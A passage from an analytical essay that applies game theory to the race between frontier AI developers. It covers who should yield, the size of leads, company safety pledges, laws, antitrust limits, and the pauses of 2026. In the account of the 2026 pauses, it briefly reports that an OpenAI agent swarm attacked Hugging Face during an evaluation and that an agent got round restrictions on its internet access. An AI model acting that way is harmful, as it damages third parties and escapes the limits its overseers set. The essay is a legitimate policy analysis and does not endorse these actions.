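| Less than *g* | Less than *g* | Prisoner's dilemma | Both press on |
| Less than *g* | More than *g* | Chicken | Either one presses on and the other yields |
| More than *g* | Less than *g* | Assurance game | Both yield, or both press on |
| More than *g* | More than *g* | No conflict | Both yield |

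In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each player is willing to yield if it is sure the other will. An outcome where one developer holds back while the other carries on is stable only in chicken.

If one developer pressing on creates all the danger, a second adds none, and the game cannot be chicken. Everyone who could cause the disaster then has to hold back, and that might be many developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries, including several programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns. However, few of the 72 can have had the compute to compete with the largest companies.

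The game may not be chicken even if each developer that yields lowers the risk. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that presses on has a separate 10% chance of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, pressing on is worth 120 and yielding is worth 100. The chance of disaster falls from 41% when all five press on to 34% when one of them yields. But however many others press on, a developer's expected payoff is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as high if it presses on as if it yields. This is therefore another prisoner's dilemma, in which all five press on and expect 71 each, although they would get 100 each if they all yielded.

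With the same risks, the game can become chicken if developers compete for a limited prize. Suppose that yielding is still worth 100, but those who press on have equal chances of winning a single extra prize of 40. Pressing on multiplies the third developer's expected payoff by 0.9 × 1.133 = 1.02, but would multiply the fourth's by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so three press on and two yield. The game could also be chicken if crowding made every developer more careless, because each extra competitor would then add more risk than the last. But if developers that press on take customers from those that yield, developers lose more by yielding as the race becomes more crowded, which makes chicken less likely.

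### What the formal models assume

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began the formal debate with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. Most of the more recent game-theory models are prisoner's dilemmas or assurance games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, likewise treats races to build capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and uses chicken only for brinkmanship.

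*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a baseline country facing an accelerated one has a lower chance, *x*. Both countries lose *c* if at least one accelerates. Before subtracting *c*, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), whatever the rival does.

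If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 12 points. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 12 and an assurance game when it is above 12. It can't be chicken however large *c* is, because the second country to accelerate is assumed to add no further loss. If most of the loss arose only when both accelerated, the same gain could make the game chicken.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar assumption, that only the winner's system can cause disaster. If disaster is *D* times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the chance that a developer's system causes disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *D*). This threshold is 10% when *D* is 9 and 1% when *D* is 99. One reader objected that decision-makers might value winning far more if they expected advanced AI to save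 them from ageing and death, which would raise the threshold. The author also accepts that mutual restraint might be the only equilibrium if a loser's system could cause disaster too and the risk is high enough.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race as a trust dilemma, because racing would increase the risks of war and loss of control for states that care most about survival. The outlook is worse in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the first developer to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole market but a failure ruins everyone, so a developer that waits gives up the market without escaping the danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

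A lead can also determine who yields. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to pause or race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from catastrophe against it. The figures below use their formulas for a case in which the loser gets nothing and a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

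If the states are evenly matched, both race when the cost is below 1.6 and both pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, then for costs between 1.35 and 3.56 the leader pauses and the other state races. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and racing would mainly add danger. This outcome resembles one of chicken's asymmetric equilibria, but nobody needs to decide who yields, because the reverse outcome is not stable. The formulas produce ordinary chicken only if catastrophe counts as a benefit.

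In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the leader also yields. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race and earn more than they would by keeping to a safe pace ("pacing"). If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If it is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

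In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that isn't too far beyond the safe level pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing until it draws level, and eventually both advance only as fast as safety does. So only one firm holds back at first, but it gives up its lead, and both must hold back later. A follower adds no danger while it is behind, so a regulator would not reduce the danger by letting the leader continue and telling the others to yield.

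A leader still has to believe that its rival will slow down after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns 1.5% less than if it had raced. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### When risk adds up across developers

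Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs competing for a commercial prize. Each also has a business that it keeps if it loses, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all three. When they race, each puts 50% of its compute into research. A common rule that maximised their joint value would cut this to 0.06%. Getting from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field would then take 69 months instead of 18.

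The next table uses Gan's chances of catastrophe, and its payoffs are calculated from his formula. Each payoff is a multiple of the value of the business that a losing lab keeps. The prize is worth three times that value.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Lab 1 expects | Labs 2 and 3 each expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 75% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Only lab 1 cuts its research to 0.06% | 57% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
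| All three follow the common rule | 6% | 1.58 | 1.58 |

When lab 1 holds back, its rivals slow down a little, from 50% to 35%. Lab 1's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while its rivals' payoffs more than double. Lab 1 would do better to return to the race, so this is not an equilibrium, as it would be in chicken when one lab yields. The game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because all three labs prefer the common rule but each would gain by breaking it.

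Gan also works out how rivals respond when a lab that has been racing slows down slightly. They speed up if the prize is less than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of the business that each lab keeps, where *N* is the number of labs, and slow down if it is more. That threshold is 3 times the value with three labs and 15 times with five. When rivals speed up, one lab's restraint makes racing more attractive to the others, as in chicken. Whether the real companies are above or below the threshold depends on how much a losing lab would keep.

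These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the research share comes out at 50%. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% rather than 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, so there is less to gain from restraint.

### How much does a yielder lose?

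The value of a lead depends partly on how quickly followers catch up. Most of the evidence compares the United States with China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. According to NDTV, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute that covered only cyber tasks found that leading Chinese models with openly available weights were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

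Opinions in Washington vary as widely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites a Stanford report suggesting that China had largely erased the American advantage in model quality, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months.

ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work. The larger figure builds on an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese labs also save money by waiting for training data to become cheaper and by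 copying methods that American labs have already shown to work. Anthropic, which competes with these labs, says they are close behind because of talent, gaps in export controls and distillation.

On this evidence, American developers could slow down together without losing the whole lead. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, halving their compute would shorten it by a little over three months. Gan's model gives a similar figure for a single lab: if it halves its research share, it finishes only about four months later, because its compute keeps growing in the meantime. Its chance of winning the prize against two equal rivals falls from 33% to 27%. A delay of a full year would lower it to 17%.

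The AI Futures Project expects a fivefold American advantage in compute to produce a smaller lead, of three to six months. It points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. A national total therefore overstates the compute any one developer can use.

American companies might lose even less of their lead by delaying releases. If following the Americans is worth six months of progress to Chinese labs, a six-month delay would deprive those labs of about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This argument weakens as American companies get better at preventing distillation. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But rivals can still buy access through resellers and learn from the visible steps a coding model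 takes.

The estimates also don't measure what a single American developer would lose by yielding alone. Other American companies with comparable compute could overtake it, and they depend less on copying its models. Even for China, the time needed to reach today's American frontier may differ from the seven months by which its best model trails American models. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. The forward-looking gap matters more to a developer considering a pause, but estimating it requires uncertain forecasts of compute, talent and how much AI will help researchers.

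### Does a lead compound?

A short delay could hurt a developer much more if AI systems do most AI research. A developer that is ahead would then have better automated researchers, which would help it build the next system sooner. In Gan's 18-month scenario, research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end as at the start, and a lab takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish.

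Suppose two labs follow this path, one three months behind the other. When the leader reaches the halfway point, the follower has covered about 30% of the distance. When the leader finishes, the follower is only halfway. The gap in capability has grown from a fifth of the distance to half of it, although the follower is still three months behind. The leader could use those three months to win customers or secure more chips, and if it kept its best systems for internal use, rivals would have less to copy.

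Other forces keep a lead from growing. More capable systems require much more compute, and in Gan's model a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its speed. Followers can copy proven methods, buy data more cheaply and train on a leader's outputs. Despite a large disadvantage in compute, Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind on average, which is hard to explain if every lead compounds. But people still did most AI research for most of that period, so the record may be a poor guide to what happens once AI systems take over the work.

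If a lead compounds, the first developers allowed to press on may refuse to yield when their turn comes, just as the rotation broke down when one player's bonus rose. If followers keep catching up within months, a developer risks less by yielding, and its rivals have less to gain by pressing on.

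## Who could designate the AI developers that hold back?

If some AI developers could safely continue while the rest held back, someone would have to decide who holds back. Companies could promise in advance when they would stop. Regulators could decide by law, governments by treaty, and industry bodies by agreement among their members. None of them has yet published rules that tell some developers to yield and others to continue. Most set the same requirements for every large developer, and the companies that held back in 2026 chose to do so themselves. But a common rule can still single out one developer if it applies only to whoever is ahead, or to whoever first reaches a certain level of capability.

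### Two company promises that don't fit together

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not originally depend on what its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 changed this in February 2026, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

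Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, the company also thought that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. A condition based on a company's lead has the same weakness, because a company that judges its own lead can avoid a pause by deciding that the lead is not significant.

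Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people still saw the policy as a promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter would have the developer that is behind hold back. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. It is uncertain how far OpenAI still holds to this promise. Its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) describes its work as guided by five newer principles,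 which its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out in April 2026.

Suppose both companies keep their promises, the risks are serious enough to justify a pause, and OpenAI accepts that Anthropic is the kind of project the Charter describes.

| Who is ahead | Anthropic's promise | OpenAI's promise | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, by a wide margin and close to AGI | Pause | Stop and assist | Both yield |
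| OpenAI, by a wide margin | No duty to pause | No duty to stop | Both may press on |
| Neither, by much | No duty to pause | Depends on who OpenAI thinks will get there first | Anthropic may press on, and OpenAI probably may too |

The two promises would settle who yields only if both companies made the same one. The leader would yield under Anthropic's promise, and the follower under OpenAI's. With Duffy and Feltovich's payoffs, either arrangement gives the company that yields 3 points and the other 9. Under the companies' current promises, both would yield if Anthropic led, and each would get 7, although either could then gain by starting again. If OpenAI led, neither would have promised to yield, and both would get nothing if both continued.

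A shared promise works less well with more developers. In the five-player example, if only the leader held back, the other four would get −2 points each and the leader −6. If the four behind held back instead, the leader would get 13 and each of them 9, but any one of them could gain a point by rejoining the race. Neither promise leaves exactly two players pressing ahead, as the example requires. The promises also bind only the companies that made them, so Google, Meta and others could carry on in every row of the table.

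Besides yielding, OpenAI promised to assist the remaining project, and its staff and computing power could make that project faster. This assistance would reduce the danger if the danger came mainly from competition, but could increase it if the danger came from speed.

### Laws that single out large developers

Lawmakers have had to decide which developers are important enough to regulate. They mostly use the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because regulators can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. California and New York add a test of company size.

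| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical incidents |
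| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above similar thresholds | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

These thresholds identify the companies that could take part in a race, but they don't separate those that should hold back from those that may continue. All five players in the worked example would be above the thresholds and have the same duties. Those duties are mostly testing, reporting and publishing, all of which a developer can do while training its next model as fast as before.

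How well such duties work depends on how seriously a company takes them. Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could game any requirements for a risk report. He says that Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's law and another that reflects how the company actually works.

The EU law comes closest to naming individual developers. The European Commission can designate even a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and can order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. One developer might then have to stop selling a model while its rivals continued. But the Commission would act because that model was dangerous, not because too many developers were continuing. An order about the European market also would not necessarily stop training elsewhere.

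A regulator that can enforce its orders also has less need to choose between developers. The players in the example average 7.6 points in a pure equilibrium, but each would get 10 if a regulator made all five yield. The regulator would let some press on only if it valued what they produced for everyone else or doubted its power to stop them. Without enforcement, a law could still work as a focal point, but only if it specified who goes ahead, which none of these laws does.

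Conflicting announcements can lead too many developers to press on, whereas conflicting prohibitions can lead too many to yield, because a developer has to obey the strictest regulator if none can overrule another. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any American federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Stricter state rules do no harm if every developer ought to hold back, but if a federal regulator had deliberately chosen two developers to continue, a single state might stop one of them.

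### What governments have agreed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each company sets its own levels, so if two companies have equally dangerous models, the one with the stricter levels has to stop first. A company that wants to keep competing therefore has a reason to set lenient levels.

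The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 also sets the same terms for all its signatories, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk. If he is right, this is not a game in which some developers can safely press on while others hold back.

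The United States and China have agreed to talk, but not about which country's developers should slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praises the White House for agreeing to a hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that, of the possible agreements he had described earlier, he considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses the most feasible. He thought agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country its deterrent.

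A treaty could set unequal limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on the total tonnage of their largest warships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan, which had the smallest share of the three, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Negotiators could limit computing power in the same way, but they would have to agree on the ratio and on how to check compliance.

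Governments could make the problem smaller even if they didn't solve it. Suppose three of the five players in the worked example are in country A and two are in country B, and each government can control its own players and wants to maximise their combined payoff. Neither government would let more than one of its players press on, because the extra damage would fall on its other players too. The governments then face the following game, with A's total payoff first.

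| | B lets one player press on | B holds back both players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lets one player press on | 22, 16 | 31, 18 |
| A holds back all three players | 27, 22 | 30, 20 |

This is ordinary two-player chicken, with two pure equilibria instead of ten. In each, one player presses on rather than two, and the combined payoff of all five players rises from 38 points to 49. The governments still have to settle whose player presses on, and that choice is worth 4 points to each of them.

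A government that acts alone designates its own developers to hold back. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a set level of capability, and suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. An American rule of this kind would make American developers yield while Chinese ones remained free to press on. InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei would instead block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies could be more careful and still keep their lead. This plan would limit what rivals could achieve by pressing on and doesn't rely on persuading them to yield.

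### What rivals may lawfully agree

The developers could try to decide among themselves who should hold back, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members exchange safety research and information about threats. Deciding which member should stop training would be very different, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

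American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors solely to restrict output as illegal, without weighing its benefits. The EU's main rule on such agreements expressly covers limits on production, technical development and investment. It can exempt some agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but developers would have to show that a pause met those conditions.

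Concern for safety may not be a defence under United States antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that the association could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to slow AI research because racing is dangerous would rest on a similar claim, although a court might view a well-defined safety standard more favourably than a general promise to slow down.

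Naming one company to yield would probably be legally riskier than asking all of them to slow down equally, because it could look like an agreement to divide the market. A payment from the companies that continue is the most obvious way to make yielding acceptable, but it could also make the arrangement harder to defend. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug company may break competition law by paying a rival to delay a competing product.

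Each company can still pause on its own. Companies can also agree on how to measure risk, provided the agreement doesn't become a way to restrict output. The cases in between are difficult. If a company publicly offers to hold back on the condition that a rival does too, American regulators may treat the offer as an invitation to collude.

The two companies differ on how far this prevents them from acting. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because OpenAI needs no exemption to improve its own safeguards or stop its own training, but it might need one to agree with Anthropic on which of them should stop.

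A government can remove much of the antitrust difficulty. If a law orders developers to slow down, they are obeying the law rather than making an agreement. Congress could also grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, though it is uncertain whether the act could cover an AI slowdown. Competition law therefore gives developers a reason to bring in an official even if they would rather settle it privately.

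### Who held back in 2026

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei later said the company had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so.

OpenAI's pauses followed an accident in July, when a swarm of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI later paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. In September the company also stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to an agent that had got round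 restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites.

Nobody outside OpenAI chose it to yield, but the accidents made it the obvious candidate. They worked rather like a visible label, although they also gave the company its own reasons to stop. If an accident always settled who yielded, every developer would have a reason to hide its accidents. In September, Amodei wrote that every leading developer should instead act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which would have given all of them a reason to hold back.

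Anthropic held back again in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and to better align the model with human intentions. No incident had prompted the delay.

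Besides giving up six weeks, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. But smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that they would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

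Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He did not claim that Anthropic's policy on leads required the delay, and said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

The next table lists the three cases that affected training alongside what rivals visibly did. Tech Trenches is the source for Anthropic's releases, and Freedom Bunker's polemical article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is the source for Google's.

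| Period | Who held back | What it paused or delayed | Who decided | Releases by rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Some training for release, for two weeks | OpenAI | – |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | Google's Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November |

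Rivals kept releasing models, but this is weak evidence that they took advantage of the pauses. A company usually trains a model well before releasing it, so a release in September mostly reflects earlier work. We would need to know how the others' training plans changed to tell whether one company's restraint made them speed up. The releases show only that no general slowdown followed immediately.

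Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic also released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, before its own delay became news. The post adds that Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk on 26 October, before Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure.

Its most serious objection is that nobody outside Anthropic could check the delay, because outsiders had not seen the original date for pretraining and will not see the new one. The author accepts that Anthropic probably did change its schedule, since a false statement to investors carries legal risks. But rivals can't use a pause to decide when to yield or press on if they can't tell when it begins or ends.

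Making a pause easier to check would help in an assurance game, where proof that one developer has stopped gives the others a reason to stop, but in chicken the same proof makes it safer and more attractive for them to continue. A developer that holds back publicly therefore risks encouraging its rivals to continue if they think they are playing chicken.

Outside evaluators could supply the proof. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have since allowed less access than they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

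### Rules that stop the leader first

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed rules for the whole industry. Amodei's proposal is an outline for American legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training or use they considered too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The remaining two proposals concern speed and come closest to determining who yields.

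The first is a waiting period before a new model can help to build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier", but exempts safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He wants to give people time to study a model before they use it to speed up further research.

The effect of a required wait depends on which models it covers. Suppose developer A finishes a new model two months before developer B finishes an equally capable one, and the wait is 90 days. If every model above a fixed level has to wait, A can use its model from day 90 and B from day 150, so A keeps its two-month lead. If only models that advance the industry's frontier have to wait, B's model may be exempt because A has already reached that level. B could then use its model from day 60, a month before A.

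The rule would then designate the leader without naming it. If A and B kept overtaking each other, they would take turns waiting. With a wait of only 14 days, A could still use its model more than six weeks before B had finished. A developer could also continue research with its older models during the wait, so a 90-day wait would delay A's progress by less than 90 days.

Amodei's other limit would tie increases in capability to improvements in safeguards. Regulators could stop any developer whose models had passed certain capability levels without enough protection, so the yielders would be the developers that failed this test. That gives each developer a reason to improve its safeguards, but it leaves the number of yielders to chance, since all five players might pass, or none. This is the right way to choose if the danger comes from a few badly protected models, but it may produce the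 wrong number of yielders if the danger comes from too many developers pressing on at once.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Anews reports that developers would have to be able to monitor a model's behaviour reliably before crossing the first threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on shared measures.

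A common ceiling also stops the leading developer first, while those behind can continue until they reach it. As in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader needs some assurance that the followers will stop at the same point. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

Both companies therefore want everyone to hold back under the same rules, and neither proposes exempting chosen developers. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can secure wide compliance. OpenAI calls on other leading developers to make the same commitment. Unlike the two companies, some people want everyone to stop altogether. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a complete halt as neither feasible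 nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework would treat the speed of research separately from the safety of each model.

### Can companies help to write the rules without favouring themselves?

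David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning to shape the rules to its own advantage. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were harming start-ups. Amodei replied later that month that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because many are its customers. He also pointed out that California's law, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its main requirements.

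This is a fairly strong reply to Sacks's charge, since a company trying to keep out small competitors would be unlikely to support a law that mostly burdens companies like itself. But a start-up that grew large enough to challenge Anthropic would lose the exemption and face the same costs, perhaps with fewer lawyers to deal with them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar objection to Amodei's new proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the biggest developers would be writing rules that keep others from joining them. He adds that Amodei has not explained who would control the officials with the power to stop a model.

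Rules can also favour one large developer over another. A developer that is ahead gains from a rule that makes everybody wait equally, because it keeps its lead, while one that is behind gains from a rule that applies only to the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a slower one. Karpf welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but doubts that the industry should police itself.

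Anthropic can answer that it accepted costs before asking rivals to do so. The size of those costs is hard to judge. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, according to Tech Trenches, but an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Even if the company benefited, its proposals might be good. The stronger reason to let somebody else set the rules is that outsiders can't easily separate a developer's judgement about safety from its interest in staying ahead.

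The danger would be greater if officials had to name the developers that must hold back, because each developer would spend resources to avoid being named. A general rule about risk gives developers less to compete for.

An auction would let a government limit the number of pressers without picking them. Suppose it sold two permits to press on and divided the proceeds equally among the five players. A permit is worth 4 points to any of them, so competition should push the price close to that. At that price, the sale would raise 8 points, or 1.6 for each player. Players who bought permits would end up with 10 − 4 + 1.6 = 7.6 points, and the others would have 6 + 1.6 = 7.6, so nobody would have a reason to mind which group they were in.

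Real developers would value permits differently, and the highest bidder would not necessarily be the safest. The government could exclude any company that failed a safety test, but somebody would have to design the test, and the developers know the most about how to do that.

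## How stable would a designation be?

Suppose the roles in the worked example are settled, so that A and B may press on and C, D and E must yield. No player gains by abandoning its role if the others keep theirs. But the players may come to doubt one another, or several may abandon their roles together. Outsiders may ignore the arrangement, members may cheat in secret, and a player that was weak when the group chose the roles may grow strong.

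### How much doubt can the players bear?

If a player expects an average of *k* others to press on, it expects to gain 3 − 2*k* points by pressing on rather than yielding, so it should yield if *k* is more than 1.5.

Suppose C trusts D and E to yield but thinks that A and B would each back down with probability *q*. C then expects 2(1 − *q*) others to press on. By pressing on too, C would gain 3 − 4(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1 points on average, which is positive when *q* is above 1/4.

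A has the opposite worry, that the yielders will press on. If A trusts B but thinks each of the three yielders will disobey with probability *r*, it expects 1 + 3*r* others to press on. Pressing on gains A 3 − 2(1 + 3*r*) = 1 − 6*r* points compared with yielding, so A should yield once *r* is above 1/6. A can tolerate less doubt than C because three players could disobey in A's case and only two in C's. With 12 yielders and the same payoffs, A should yield once *r* is above 1/24.

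The two kinds of doubt partly cancel. C has more reason to yield if it doubts D and E as well as A and B, because it then expects more players to press on. C yields as long as *q* is at most 1/4 + *r*, and A presses on as long as *r* is at most 1/6 + *q*/3. If everyone thinks all the others are equally likely to depart from their roles, the yielders are never tempted to press on, and A and B press on as long as that probability is at most 1/4. One-sided doubt is more likely to upset the designation, for example when everyone thinks A and B may lose their nerve but nobody doubts the yielders.

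A designation would withstand more doubt if any designated yielder that pressed on were fined. With a fine of *F* points, C is tempted to press on only if *q* is above (1 + *F*)/4. A fine of one point therefore raises the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2. With a fine of 3 points, C does best to yield whatever it believes, so A and B can rely on it to yield. But an authority that can collect 3 points from C can probably collect them from A and B too. It would then do better to hold back all five players, which raises their total from 38 points to 50.

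A list of substitutes is easier to arrange. If A backs down, C takes its place, while D and E stay where they are. C then has no reason to act on a guess about whether A will back down. This works only if everyone can see A back down and C can take over while the place is still worth having.

### Can several players gain by leaving together?

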